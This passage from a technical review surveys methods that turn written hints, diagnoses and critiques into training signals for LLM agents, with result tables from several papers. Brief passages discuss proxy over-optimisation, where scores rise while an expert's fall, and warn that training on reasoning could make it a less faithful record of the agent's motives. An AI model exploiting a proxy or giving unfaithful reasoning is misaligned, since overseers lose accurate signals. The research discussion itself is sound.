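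| Diagnoses reduced to one reward per turn | 31.4% | 17.5% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 17.8% | 65.0% |
| HINT | 34.9% | 19.6% | 68.8% |

HINT's lead over GRPO on the retail tasks is small, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, but HINT used one attempt per task instead of eight and about half the GPU time (4.87 GPU-hours against 9.60).

A diagnosis can move the training signal from the symptom of a mistake to its cause. In one attempt, the agent invented a customer's name instead of asking for it, then entered it in a tool that searches by name and postcode. The tool returned only "user not found". Given only this reply, the teacher disagreed with the agent mainly on the invented name, but given the diagnosis, it disagreed on the choice of tool. Across all turns where the agent chose the wrong tool, the tool's name accounted for 2.2% of the disagreement between teacher and agent when the teacher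 was given only the reply, and 37.6% with HINT.

The diagnoses don't have to be very good. One of the researchers checked 75 of them and rated 58.6% correct, 9.3% partly correct, 17.3% wrong and 14.7% too empty to be useful. Some attributed an earlier mistake to the latest turn, and others were based on facts the agent could only have learned later. Because HINT uses a diagnosis only to condition the teacher, a wrong one distorts the targets for a single turn. Training the agent to imitate the corrected actions makes it copy the mistake, which may explain why that method scored 5.8 points lower than HINT on the retail tasks.

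HINT's loss contains no reward term. The outcome appears only as text in the prompts for the teacher and the model that writes the diagnoses. The method can therefore learn from a single failed attempt, where GRPO's advantage is always zero. But there is also no reward to counteract a systematic error in the diagnoses. Liu and colleagues don't claim that HINT helps when the model can't recognise what went wrong.

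### Targeted guidance

Frans and colleagues combine a local hint with rewards in a method they call targeted guidance. They start from a list of criteria, such as calling a tool in the right format or including a table in the final message. Each criterion has its own reward and its own feedback string, a fixed piece of text that tells the agent what to do. When a turn fails a criterion, the trainer inserts the string just before that turn and uses the model's new probabilities as the teacher. The loss is

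$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{t \in F} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, f_t)]\big)$$

Here $t$ counts turns, $F$ is the set of turns that fail a criterion, $s_t$ is everything before turn $t$, and $f_t$ is the feedback string. The GRPO term uses a weighted sum of the task reward and the reward for each criterion. The trainer compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary. It averages the KL term over all the tokens in an attempt so that a long stretch of looping text doesn't dominate the update.

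In the search-tool case, targeted guidance taught the agent the `num_lines` format without hurting its coding performance. The teacher's predictions differed sharply from the student's only at the token where the two formats diverge. The teacher is the same model that had not followed examples of the format thousands of tokens earlier in its prompt, so it probably helped that the reminder came directly before the call.

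The method rests on a standard argument about policy improvement. Let $A^\pi(s,a)$ be the advantage of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy $\pi$. A teacher $\mu$ points in a useful direction if its actions have a positive average advantage in the states the student visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s)}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big] > 0$$

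If the agent followed $\mu$ in a small fraction $\epsilon$ of its decisions, its expected reward would rise roughly in proportion to $\epsilon$. The argument is also a reason to keep the teacher as similar to the student as possible, since any unnecessary difference could affect the code. Frans and colleagues therefore insert the string locally and leave all other turns out of the KL loss.

They treat both conditions as rules of thumb. A gradient step on the KL loss differs from following the teacher some of the time. Agrawal and colleagues' example of the mediocre action showed that such a step can lower the reward even when the teacher is better on average. Frans and colleagues screen the feedback strings by having the base model generate text with each string in its prompt and keeping only the strings that raise the average score. This screen could reject useful strings, because Hübotter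 and colleagues improved a student by adding error messages that barely changed the teacher's accuracy.

### When the extra loss disappears

Distillation can keep pulling on a model that no longer needs correcting. Almost any text inserted into a prompt shifts the probabilities a little, so the KL divergence between student and teacher stays above zero even if the student already behaves perfectly. Suppose a turn fails a criterion with probability $q$. If every turn counts, the expected loss per turn is the average divergence over all turns, which never quite reaches zero. If only failed turns count, it is

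$$q \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}} \mid \text{the turn fails}\big]$$

and it goes to zero as the failures become rare. Only the GRPO loss then remains, and its rewards for the criteria keep the agent from dropping the new habits. Frans and colleagues conclude that the extra loss doesn't stop training from converging to an optimal policy, provided that some policy can meet every criterion.

That condition is hard to meet. If two criteria conflict, some turns will always fail and the extra loss will never disappear. The extra loss also remained active in the paper's main experiment, where the agent still failed one of the criteria in 45% of cases at the end of training.

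### Seven habits of style

That experiment used the seven habits of style that GRPO alone had only partly taught. The agent was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model, which saw each software problem only once during training. A judge model checked the style of the final message, and hidden tests checked the code. The figures are the share of attempts that met each criterion:

| Criterion | Coding reward only | GRPO with style rewards | Distillation without style rewards | Fine-tuning on rewritten turns | Targeted guidance |
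|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Solution description | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Request order | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Approval | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Bold text | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Commands run | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Suggested work | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Coding pass rate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

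Targeted guidance raised scores on the three criteria that GRPO had left at 0.00, bringing them to 0.85, 0.55 and 0.64, and the agent trained with it matched the coding pass rate of the agent trained only to code. Pass rates varied by about 0.05 from step to step near the end of training, and Frans and colleagues do not report how much results vary across repeated runs. The gap between 0.33 and 0.30 is therefore weak evidence that distillation on its own harms coding.

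The "commands run" criterion is the best evidence for using both signals. Rewards alone left it at 0.00 and distillation alone brought it to 0.01, but together they reached 0.64. A plausible explanation is that the hints produce the first few successes and the reward then amplifies them. A group of 32 attempts has a 28% chance of containing at least one success when the success rate is 1%, and no chance when it is zero.

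In the fine-tuning baseline, the teacher rewrote each failed turn and the agent learned to imitate the new version during reinforcement learning. Two other baselines also had the teacher write new turns, but rewarded the agent's earlier turns using the probability it gave the new ones. These two had coding pass rates of 0.20 and 0.14. Frans and colleagues suspect that the rewritten turns had unintended effects on the code. Training was also asynchronous, so a rewritten turn could be out of date by the time the agent learned from it. The fine-tuned agent hardly learned to write tables either (0.01), though the same hints taught the distilled agent to do so in 77% of attempts. The fine-tuning baseline may have learned little from its examples, in which case the comparison would underestimate the method.

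### Poems, entropy and oscillation

The seven criteria concern only the last message of an attempt. To test feedback on every turn, Frans and colleagues required the agent to write a status report as a poem in each turn, which the starting model wouldn't do on its own. GRPO improved the agent's coding but never got it to write the poems. Distillation without a reward for poems taught the agent to write them, but not consistently, and its coding got worse. With targeted guidance, the agent started writing the poems and kept most of its coding performance.

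When they gave the hint on every turn, including turns that already contained a poem, the coding pass rate fell. This is the most direct evidence for restricting feedback to failed turns, because the rewards and the hint stayed the same.

Setting the weight $\lambda$ high improved style faster at first, but then the entropy of the agent's choices spiked, its outputs grew longer, and both coding and style collapsed. Some increase in entropy is normal when a model learns to take actions it previously gave low probability. Frans and colleagues suggest that the spike arises because the student and teacher share parameters. When the student becomes less certain, so does the teacher, and the next update pushes the student further in the same direction. A low, fixed $\lambda$ avoided the collapse but slowed learning.

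Leaving the agent's reasoning out of the distillation loss caused a different problem, in which the agent learned some style criteria while losing others, then swapped again. When the loss also covered the reasoning, the scores rose steadily. The agent's reasoning before the final message now included reminders such as "I should format this nicely with proper markdown," instead of discussing only the code. A list of reminders can cover several requirements at once, which may be why the agent stopped losing some criteria as it learned others. However, training the reasoning this way could also make it a less reliable record of why the agent acts as it does.

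Experiments have demonstrated targeted guidance only for style and format in software engineering tasks. Someone has to write a feedback string for every criterion, and the string is the same whatever the agent did wrong. Nobody has shown that a fixed reminder can teach an agent to find a bug it would otherwise miss, and GRPO already improves the pass rate without such reminders. Frans and colleagues also assume that the criteria are mostly independent of task success, which is true of bold text but not of a rule about how many files to read before an edit.

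### Composer 2.5

Cursor used a version of the method to train Composer 2.5, a coding model it released in May 2026. According to Cursor, attempts during training can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. When the agent calls a tool that isn't available, the trainer inserts a hint that begins "Reminder: Available tools" and lists the available tools. The hint lowers the teacher's probability for the wrong tool and raises it for a valid one. The distillation loss applies only to that turn, while training still uses the reward for the whole attempt. Cursor used such hints for several kinds of behaviour, including coding style and communication.

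This shows that the method can run at the scale of a commercial product, since Cursor built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. The hints' contribution is unclear because Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version and published no comparison without the hints. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026), an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that the model scored 63 on a composite index of coding tests, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65. Such an index mostly measures whether the agent completes its tasks, and Cursor says that existing benchmarks don't capture communication style well.

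### Weighting turns by how much hindsight changes them

Targeted guidance needs a check that marks each turn as passed or failed. Many tasks have no such check, so other researchers estimate from the attempt itself which turns deserve attention. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use only what the environment returned. Their method, TRIAL, gives a frozen copy of the model the immediate result of each turn, such as the web page that a click opened. It then measures how much that result changes the log-probability of each token the agent wrote. Let $\Delta_{k,t}$ be this change for token $t$ of turn $k$. The score of a turn is the average size of the change, and its weight compares that score with the average over the attempt:

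$$s_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_t |\Delta_{k,t}|, \qquad w_k = \frac{s_k}{\bar s}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of tokens in the turn. If three turns of equal length have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their weights are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. TRIAL then adds a term to the GRPO loss that pushes each token up or down in proportion to $w_k\Delta_{k,t}$. The size of the change therefore counts twice, and the third turn gets nine times the push of the first, not three times.

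With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, TRIAL raised success on WebShop from GRPO's 56.4% to 75.2%. Zheng and colleagues also tested the same loss with equal weights, and with each turn's weight reassigned to another turn of the same attempt:

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.4% | 62.9% | 58.2% |
| Equal weights | 62.8% | 60.0% | 57.5% |
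| Shuffled weights | 56.8% | 66.4% | 64.2% |
| TRIAL | 75.2% | 68.6% | 68.7% |

On WebShop, putting the weight on the right turn made a large difference. On ALFWorld's household tasks, shuffled weights gave most of the improvement over equal weights, and placing them correctly added only 2.2 and 4.5 points, or three and six games. Each result comes from a single training run. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the gain over GRPO on WebShop was 3.2 points.

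TRIAL's score for each turn depends on what the environment reveals immediately afterwards. If the coding agent omits `num_lines`, the call gets a high score because of the error message. If the agent edits the wrong file, the tool reports a successful save, and the edit may score no higher than a routine step. Zheng and colleagues note that the score doesn't measure the turn's effect on the final reward.

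### Written hints only at the mistakes

*AHEAD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds written hints for mistakes that the environment doesn't explain. The method uses only ordinary GRPO on successful attempts. For a failed attempt, the teacher receives the environment's reply at every step. A separate language model, Claude Opus 4.7, also reviews the attempt, marks the critical errors and writes a correction for each, such as "Go to diningtable 1 to find the target object". The teacher receives these corrections only at the marked steps.

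AHEAD doesn't add a distillation loss. It multiplies the GRPO advantage of each token by a factor based on $\delta$, the teacher's log-probability for the token minus the student's:

$$\tilde A = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\big(e^{\mathrm{sgn}(A)\,\delta},\,0.8,\,1.2\big)\big]$$

Like the earlier method that spreads GRPO's advantage over tokens, AHEAD can't reverse the direction of an update or learn from a group in which every attempt fails. In the coding agent's group with one success, each failure has an advantage of −0.38. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 at the start of training, so the misplaced bracket would get −0.42 and a token the teacher approves of would get −0.34. The weight then falls to zero over the first 50 of 150 training steps.

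The reported gains are large for such a small change. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 81.2% to 94.5% on ALFWorld and from 72.6% to 83.6% on WebShop. But Jin and colleagues took the GRPO scores from an earlier paper, and the tests have only 128 tasks. One of their ablations also suggests that results vary a lot between runs. When the analysing model could mark only one error per attempt, the 3-billion-parameter agent's success on WebShop fell from 73.4% to 47.7%, below GRPO's 63.3%. The method never changes an advantage by more than 10%, so it is unlikely to have caused such a large drop by itself.

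The other ablations mostly had the expected effect. On ALFWorld, removing the written hints lowered scores by 7.0 to 14.1 points across three models, and removing the environment's replies lowered them by 4.7 to 7.8. Applying the feedback to successful attempts as well reduced scores by 18.8 points with the smallest model and 1.5 with the largest. Cheaper analysing models also worked, and with the smallest agent, the results for four of them were within a point of each other.

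Skipping successful attempts is a coarser rule than skipping successful turns. In Cursor's example, an agent that calls an unavailable tool may still finish the task. AHEAD would then leave the bad call uncorrected, while targeted guidance would correct it.

### One comment for the whole attempt

Placing feedback at a precise step isn't always better. *SEED* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the current model summarise each finished attempt as a short "skill", such as a workflow that succeeded or a mistake to avoid. The teacher reads the same skill at every turn. SEED adds its distillation loss to GRPO and gives each token the agent wrote a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher if the skill makes the token more likely.

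SEED reached 91.8% on ALFWorld with a 3-billion-parameter model. The paper gives 75.0% for GRPO, but SEED's figure is the plain average of six task types, and GRPO's listed scores average 70.7% when calculated the same way. Most of the difference doesn't depend on distillation during reinforcement learning, since SEED still scored 87.0% without it. Before reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues fine-tune the model to write skills, using 1,440 attempts that a larger model, GLM-5.2, has analysed. This fine-tuning amounts to training the agent to predict critiques of its own attempts, so SEED may be better evidence for feedback modelling than for any way of distributing feedback over turns.

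*HindSearch* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to answer questions with a search engine. After each failed attempt, a judge reads the transcript and the correct answer and writes one or two sentences on what the agent should have done. The teacher reads this critique before every search in the attempt. The distillation loss covers only the search queries, not the final answer, and is added to the GRPO loss with a weight of 0.01.

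| Version | Average accuracy on seven question sets |
|---|---|
| Search-R1, the strongest earlier baseline | 33.6% |
| Critique at every search | 39.4% |
| Critique only at the earliest critical step | 35.5% |
| Judge without the correct answer | 34.7% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters instead of 27 billion | 34.8% |

Repeating the critique at every search scored 3.9 points higher than placing it only at the step where the attempt first went wrong. The tests contain more than 50,000 questions, and a second run of the full method scored 39.2%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But these attempts have at most four turns, and the result may not hold for longer tasks. Advice such as "look for the director's birthplace, not the film's location" applies to nearly every query in a short attempt, whereas a reminder about `num_lines` is irrelevant to most of a coding agent's calls.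 The single-critique version also trains on fewer tokens, which may account for part of the gap.

Most of the gain depends on the judge knowing the answer, so the critiques might give it away. The improvement was almost the same on the two question sets used in training (5.85 points) and on the five others (5.80), so the agent didn't just memorise training answers. It could still have learned to guess an answer and search for that guess, a habit that would carry over to new questions.

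The methods also differ in which tokens they compare, and this affects what an agent can learn from the text:

| Method | Text in the teacher's prompt | Turns that the text affects | Tokens compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | Diagnosis of the turn, tool's reply and outcome | Every turn with a diagnosis | The student's 100 most likely |
| Targeted guidance | Fixed string for the failed criterion | Failed turns | Whole vocabulary |
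| TRIAL | Immediate result of the turn | All, with different weights | Those the agent wrote |
| AHEAD | Immediate result, plus a hint at errors | All turns of failed attempts | Those the agent wrote |
| SEED | One skill for the attempt | All | Those the agent wrote |
| HindSearch | One critique of the attempt | Searches in failed attempts | Those the agent wrote |

If the agent always closes the bracket too early, HINT and targeted guidance can raise the probability of the comma directly. TRIAL can raise it only indirectly, by making the bracket less likely. AHEAD can do the same if another attempt at the same task succeeds. The text losses in SEED and HindSearch never lower the probability of a token the agent wrote, so on this call the hint could at best leave the bracket's probability unchanged.

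The published scores can't show which method is best, because the papers report different results for the same baseline. GRPO with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model succeeded on 56.4% of WebShop tasks in TRIAL's experiments, but on 38.3% in the AHEAD and SEED papers, which used a smaller set of test tasks. This 18.1-point difference is almost as large as TRIAL's improvement.

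## Turning written feedback into rewards and value estimates

When a judge turns written feedback into a single score, as in OpenClaw-RL, the score keeps only the verdict on a turn. A more careful conversion can also keep track of which words a remark was about, and a critic that writes its value estimates in prose can keep the reason and the suggested fix.

### Rewards for quoted passages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, trained a reward model that quotes the good and bad passages of an answer. GPT-4o first provides examples. It reasons about an answer, writes a critique, and lists "good spans" and "poor spans" that it copies from the answer and that the critique must support. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns to write the same critiques and lists. When the policy trains, software finds each quoted span in the answer and gives every token a reward:

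$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if token } t \text{ is in a good span} \\ -1 & \text{if token } t \text{ is in a poor span} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

PPO uses these rewards instead of a single reward at the end. A token's advantage is the sum of its own reward and the later ones, with a discount for each token in between.

Suppose the critique of the failed search call reads "the query is fine, but the call ends without `num_lines`". The reward model marks the tool name and the query as good and the closing bracket as poor. If each part is one token, the discount is 0.95 and the value estimates are still zero, the advantages are:

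| Part of the call | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | +1 | 1 + 0.95 − 0.90 = +1.05 |
| Query | +1 | 1 − 0.95 = +0.05 |
| Closing bracket | −1 | −1.00 |

In a group with one success in eight, GRPO would give the tool name, the query and the bracket the same advantage of −0.38. Here, by contrast, the tool name becomes more likely and the bracket less likely. The query loses nearly all its credit because it comes just before the mistake. A trained value function would remove this effect because it would predict the penalty regardless of the query.

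The most useful word in the critique, `num_lines`, doesn't appear in the call, so no token can receive a reward for it. Penalising the bracket makes the comma more likely, but nothing in the rewards indicates which argument should follow. An example from Wang and colleagues shows the same limitation. A function has to decide whether two strings of brackets balance when joined in either order, and the critique is that the code never joins them. The reward model marks a loop over the first string as the poor span. After training, the policy wrote a correct function, whereas PPO with a single score of −2 did not produce one. But the rewards only discouraged the loop, and the policy had to find the missing checks itself.

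### Is this just a number again?

One can object that the policy learns only from a row of numbers, not from the critique itself. The critique's explanation and proposed fix are lost, so two critiques that mark the same passage produce the same update even if one of them recommends the wrong fix. Wang and colleagues largely accept this, writing that language "conditions what gets updated and where", but they reply that a single reward lacks this information about location.

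An older method allows a fairly direct test of how much location is worth. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model to rewrite poor answers into ones that people prefer. Tokens before the first change get +1. After that, tokens that disagree with the rewriting model get −1 and the others get 0. Zhou and colleagues ran PPO with these token rewards, and also with their sum as one reward for the whole answer. GPT-4 compared the results with the starting model's answers:

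| Task and model size | Ordinary reward model | Sum of token rewards | Token rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries, 2B | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Dialogue summaries, 7B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Safe replies, 2B | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Safe replies, 7B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The figures are win rates. For summaries, nearly all of the gain remained when a single number scored the whole answer, so the gain came from a better overall judgement of the answer. For safe replies, most of the gain depended on keeping information about which parts of the answer the feedback applied to.

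Text2Grad's results show that the marks also have to be accurate. On four sets of Python problems, the starting model solved 61.1% on average, PPO with one score per answer reached 62.5%, and Text2Grad reached 66.1%. When GPT-4o marked the spans without first reasoning in writing, the result fell to 59.2%, below the starting model. On summaries of Reddit posts, labelling about 70% of the tokens instead of 30% lowered the overlap with human summaries (ROUGE-L) from 0.291 to 0.196, below PPO's 0.262.

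So the text helps mainly by making the marks more accurate, though they are still far from perfect. On code, GPT-4o agreed with 84% of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor, but on general questions it agreed with only 46%. The PPO baseline for code also used a learned score, so the comparison doesn't show that marked spans beat a reward from running the tests.

A model can also find which tokens a reward concerns without a critique. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) deals with tasks that have several rewards, such as one for correct formatting and one for a database query that runs. The model rescores its response with the information from every verifier in the prompt, then again with one verifier's information left out. The tokens whose predictions change most are the ones that this verifier's reward concerns. If a query has a wrong column, most of the penalty goes to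 the column names, and the credit for formatting goes to the tags.

### A critic that writes its predictions

PPO's value function summarizes everything that might happen after an action in one number. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) has the critic reason in writing before it gives this number. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the number with text. Its critic reads the situation and the agent's latest action, then writes a few sentences on what will probably happen next. It also states whether the action was optimal and, if not, how to improve it. If the coding agent edited a file before searching, the critic might predict that the hidden tests will fail and suggest searching first.

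An ordinary critic can learn from single steps because the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the value of what comes next:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Hong and colleagues carry this idea over to text. They take a stored step and show a slowly updated copy of the model what happened right after the action. The copy predicts how the task will continue from there, then combines the observed result with its prediction into one description and a verdict. The critic, which sees only the situation and the action, trains to write the same text. With $M_\theta$ for the critic, $\bar\theta$ for the copy's weights and $\mathcal{B}$ for the combining step, the loss is

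$$L_{\text{critic}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{B}M_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,M_\theta(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)$$

At the end of a task, the copy can read the final score. Repeated updates then pass this information back to earlier and earlier actions. Since the loss is computed from single steps, old attempts can still be used for training.

To improve the policy, the same model reads its action and the critique, then writes a better action $a^r$. Training then minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(a^r \mid s)$, so the model learns to choose this action without the critique. Unlike in Song and colleagues' training on revised answers, the reward affects the policy only through the critique, so no numerical signal counteracts the critic's mistakes about an action.

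In one example from τ-bench, a customer wants "a couple of exchanges", but the shop's rules allow the agent to modify an order only once. The agent is about to exchange one item when the critic predicts that a later call to exchange the other will fail. In the revised action, the agent first asks the customer whether anything else needs changing.

Hong and colleagues tested the method on 500 retail requests from τ-bench and on 20 Questions, in which the agent has to guess an object. The table gives success rates in percent:

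| Training | 20 Questions, 7B | Retail, 7B | 20 Questions, 32B | Retail, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | 12.6 | 21 | 22.0 | 35 |
| PPO | 17.2 | 31 | 24.0 | 52 |
| GRPO | 18.4 | 32 | 25.6 | 49 |
| Revision after reading past attempts, no critic | 12.4 | 24 | 26.8 | 35 |
| Critic picks the best of four actions | 24.2 | 29 | 31.4 | 51 |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic | 26.0 | 42 | 32.1 | 56 |

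In 20 Questions, using the critic only to choose among four sampled actions gave almost the full gain. In the retail tasks, the smaller model also needed the critic's advice on what to do instead, which raised success from 29% to 42%. With the larger model, the lead over PPO shrank to four percentage points, or about 20 requests. On mathematics problems, which take a single step, the smaller model did slightly better without the learned critic (57.1% against 56.2%).

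The written value includes the reason for the judgment and a way to fix the action, but it is less precise than a number. In these experiments, the critic wrote one possible future and a yes or no, which can't express that an action works 60% of the time. Hong and colleagues suggest that the critic may need to write several futures per action in less predictable environments.

Hong and colleagues also prove that the method converges to the best policy, but only under the strong assumptions that combining two descriptions acts like adding discounted feature vectors inside the model and that a revised action is never worse than the original. In practice, every run eventually collapsed to a score of zero, because training eroded the model's ability to follow the prompts that produce the targets and revisions. They stopped their runs before this happened. Penalising drift from the original model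 prevented the collapse, but the extra training this allowed brought little improvement.

### Rewarding the critic for useful comments

*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) trains the critic on the effect of its comments, because an accurate prediction may not help the agent that reads it. The actor writes an answer $y_0$, the critic writes a comment $z$ on it, and the actor writes a revised answer $y_1$. A program checks $y_1$, and both models train to maximise the same expected reward, $\mathbb{E}[R(y_1)]$.

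Their method, Bi-NAC, treats this as a bilevel problem, in which the critic should choose its comments with an actor in mind that has adapted to them as well as possible. For a given first answer, let $p(z)$ be the current actor's chance of a correct revision after reading $z$, and $p^*(z)$ the fully adapted actor's chance. The critic's update then weights each comment by

$$(1+\lambda)\,p(z) - \lambda\,p^*(z)$$

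With $\lambda = 1$, a comment that works 40% of the time now and 60% after adaptation gets a weight of 0.2, while one that works 40% of the time in both cases gets 0.4. The extra term therefore favours comments that the actor can already use, although Singh and colleagues describe the aim as reward after adaptation. Because the two models share one objective, the bilevel problem has the same optimum as training them together, so the term can only change how training reaches that optimum.

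Singh and colleagues compared several versions on 500 mathematics problems with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They report the accuracy of revised answers and the improvement over first answers, and subtracting one from the other gives the accuracy of the first answers:

| Critic | Actor | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 25.8% | 35.4% |
| Fixed feedback | Trained | 32.2% | 39.6% |
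| Trained | Untrained | 29.2% | 38.0% |
| Trained | Trained, without the extra term | 32.2% | 41.8% |
| Trained | Trained, with the extra term | 35.2% | 46.6% |

The trained critic beats fixed feedback by seven points. The ablation describes the fixed feedback as a generic request to think carefully, but the paper's introduction attributes the same 39.6% to comments from a frozen model. If the ablation is right, the seven points are a trained critic's advantage over almost no feedback. The extra term's 4.8-point gain is also less certain than it looks, because the two rows with an untrained actor already differ by 3.4 points on the first answer, before the critic has written anything.

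Plain GRPO reached 36.6% with a single answer, so Bi-NAC didn't make the actor better at answering alone. Bi-NAC helps only when the critic comments. The critic needn't be a separate or stronger model, because one model playing both roles reached 46.8%. Song and colleagues had seen little benefit on mathematics from a similar reward alone, so the result may depend on the model and the training setup. Neither experiment involved agents that use tools.

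### Expert comments and a proxy reward

No program can check whether a story is good, and experts can't read the hundred thousand stories that reinforcement learning may require. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) let the expert comment on a small sample and use the comments to improve a proxy, a cheaper model that scores everything else. The danger is over-optimisation, where the proxy's scores keep rising while the expert's fall. This can happen whenever the policy drifts towards outputs that the proxy scores too highly, even if the policy doesn't seek reward as a goal.

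In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The proxy was the same kind of model as the policy. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton measure every other method by the share of this gain it recovers.

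The version that needs fewer resources changes the proxy's prompt and leaves its weights alone. For the stories, the expert model turns ten graded examples into a scoring guide, and the trainer generates 20 of these guides and keeps the three that agree best with the expert. The policy trains on the proxy's scores for 50 steps, then the expert grades 100 new outputs. If the expert's average score has dropped by more than one standard deviation, training stops, the expert comments on fresh outputs, and the trainer rewrites the guides. Choosing the guides and watching for over-optimisation took most of the expert's time.

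The other version fine-tunes the proxy on the expert's written gradings. This proxy was robust enough that Ye and Benton updated it at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps instead of waiting for a decline.

| Policy and proxy | Share of the gain recovered | Reduction in expert gradings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, proxy with the expert's prompt | 8% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, comments in the proxy's prompt | up to 35% | 50 times |
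| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned proxy | about 80% | up to 20 times |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned proxy with more data | 100% | 3 times |
| Haiku 4.5, proxy with the expert's prompt | 39% | – |
| Haiku 4.5, comments in the proxy's prompt | up to 35% | 30 times |
| Haiku 4.5, fine-tuned proxy | 100% | 10 times |

Adding comments to the prompt did not make Haiku 4.5 a better proxy. Even for Qwen3-8B, the guides helped little after their first revision. Fine-tuning worked for both models, but it needs thousands of gradings to start with, and fine-tuning on small sets at first made Qwen3-8B a worse proxy.

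The comments make a difference even though the policy never reads them. In one variant, the proxy read the expert's comments, wrote its own grading, and was then trained to produce that grading without seeing the comments. It learned as much from the comments alone as from comments and scores together. A proxy trained only on the scores, with several times as much data, was over-optimised within 200 steps after every update. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the comments' content, because the score-only proxy output a number directly and couldn't reason in writing first.

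Each result comes from one or two runs, and both experts were language models. Human experts may write shorter comments and disagree with each other more.

### Why a fixed predictor goes stale

Ye and Benton also derive when training on a proxy should help. To a first approximation, one step changes the expert's average score by

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}\big]$$

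where $\eta$ is the step size. The change is positive as long as the proxy's advantages correlate with the expert's scores on what the policy currently writes. Training changes what the policy writes, and the correlation fell as it went on. (The formula was also too optimistic. It mostly predicted gains even while the expert's score was falling, perhaps because incoherent or overlong outputs cause sudden drops.) When Ye and Benton restarted training from the original Qwen3-8B, a proxy that had seen only that model's stories couldn't recover the full gain. Proxies from later rounds could.

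In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this decay step by step. Their policy proposes changes to how other language models are trained, and testing one proposal takes a whole training run. A frozen model, GPT-6-sol, therefore predicts the gain from each proposal, using the results of 100 real experiments included in its prompt. In one run, these results stayed fixed. In another, Lin and colleagues periodically tested some of the proposals that GPT-6-sol rated highest and added the new results to the prompt.

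They then checked how often the predicted and real advantages had the same sign, which would happen about half the time by chance:

| Training step | Same sign, fixed records | Same sign, refreshed records | Rewarded proposals that were below average, fixed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 18% |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 46% |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 55% |

At step 16 both runs still used the same records, so the gap there reflects variation between runs. The fixed predictor was barely better than chance by step 64 and worse than chance by step 128. The refreshed records caused the difference. Lin and colleagues scored the same proposals from step 96 with both sets of records, and ranked 46% of pairs correctly with the old set and 61% with the new one.

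A single bad prediction can lead most of a run's proposals to include a harmful change. The predictor estimated a reward gain of 0.7 to 1.25 from changing how much text a small model called NanoChat processes per update, but the real effect was about −1.46. In the run with fixed records, the share of NanoChat proposals that included this change rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In the other run, seven real tests showed that the prediction was wrong, and the share fell to 8%.

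Which outputs get tested matters too. With 200 real experiments in total, testing the highest-rated proposals during training gave an average gain of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte on conventional language models. Collecting all the experiments in advance gave 14.8, and testing random proposals during training gave 10.8. Random tests found the NanoChat mistake later, and one lucky result led the predictor to favour a harmful change to another model. Ye and Benton, by contrast, saw no benefit from choosing which stories the expert should comment on. They selected stories on which the proxy was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert, and didn't try the ones the proxy rated highest.

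## When both signals are worth their cost, and when feedback misleads

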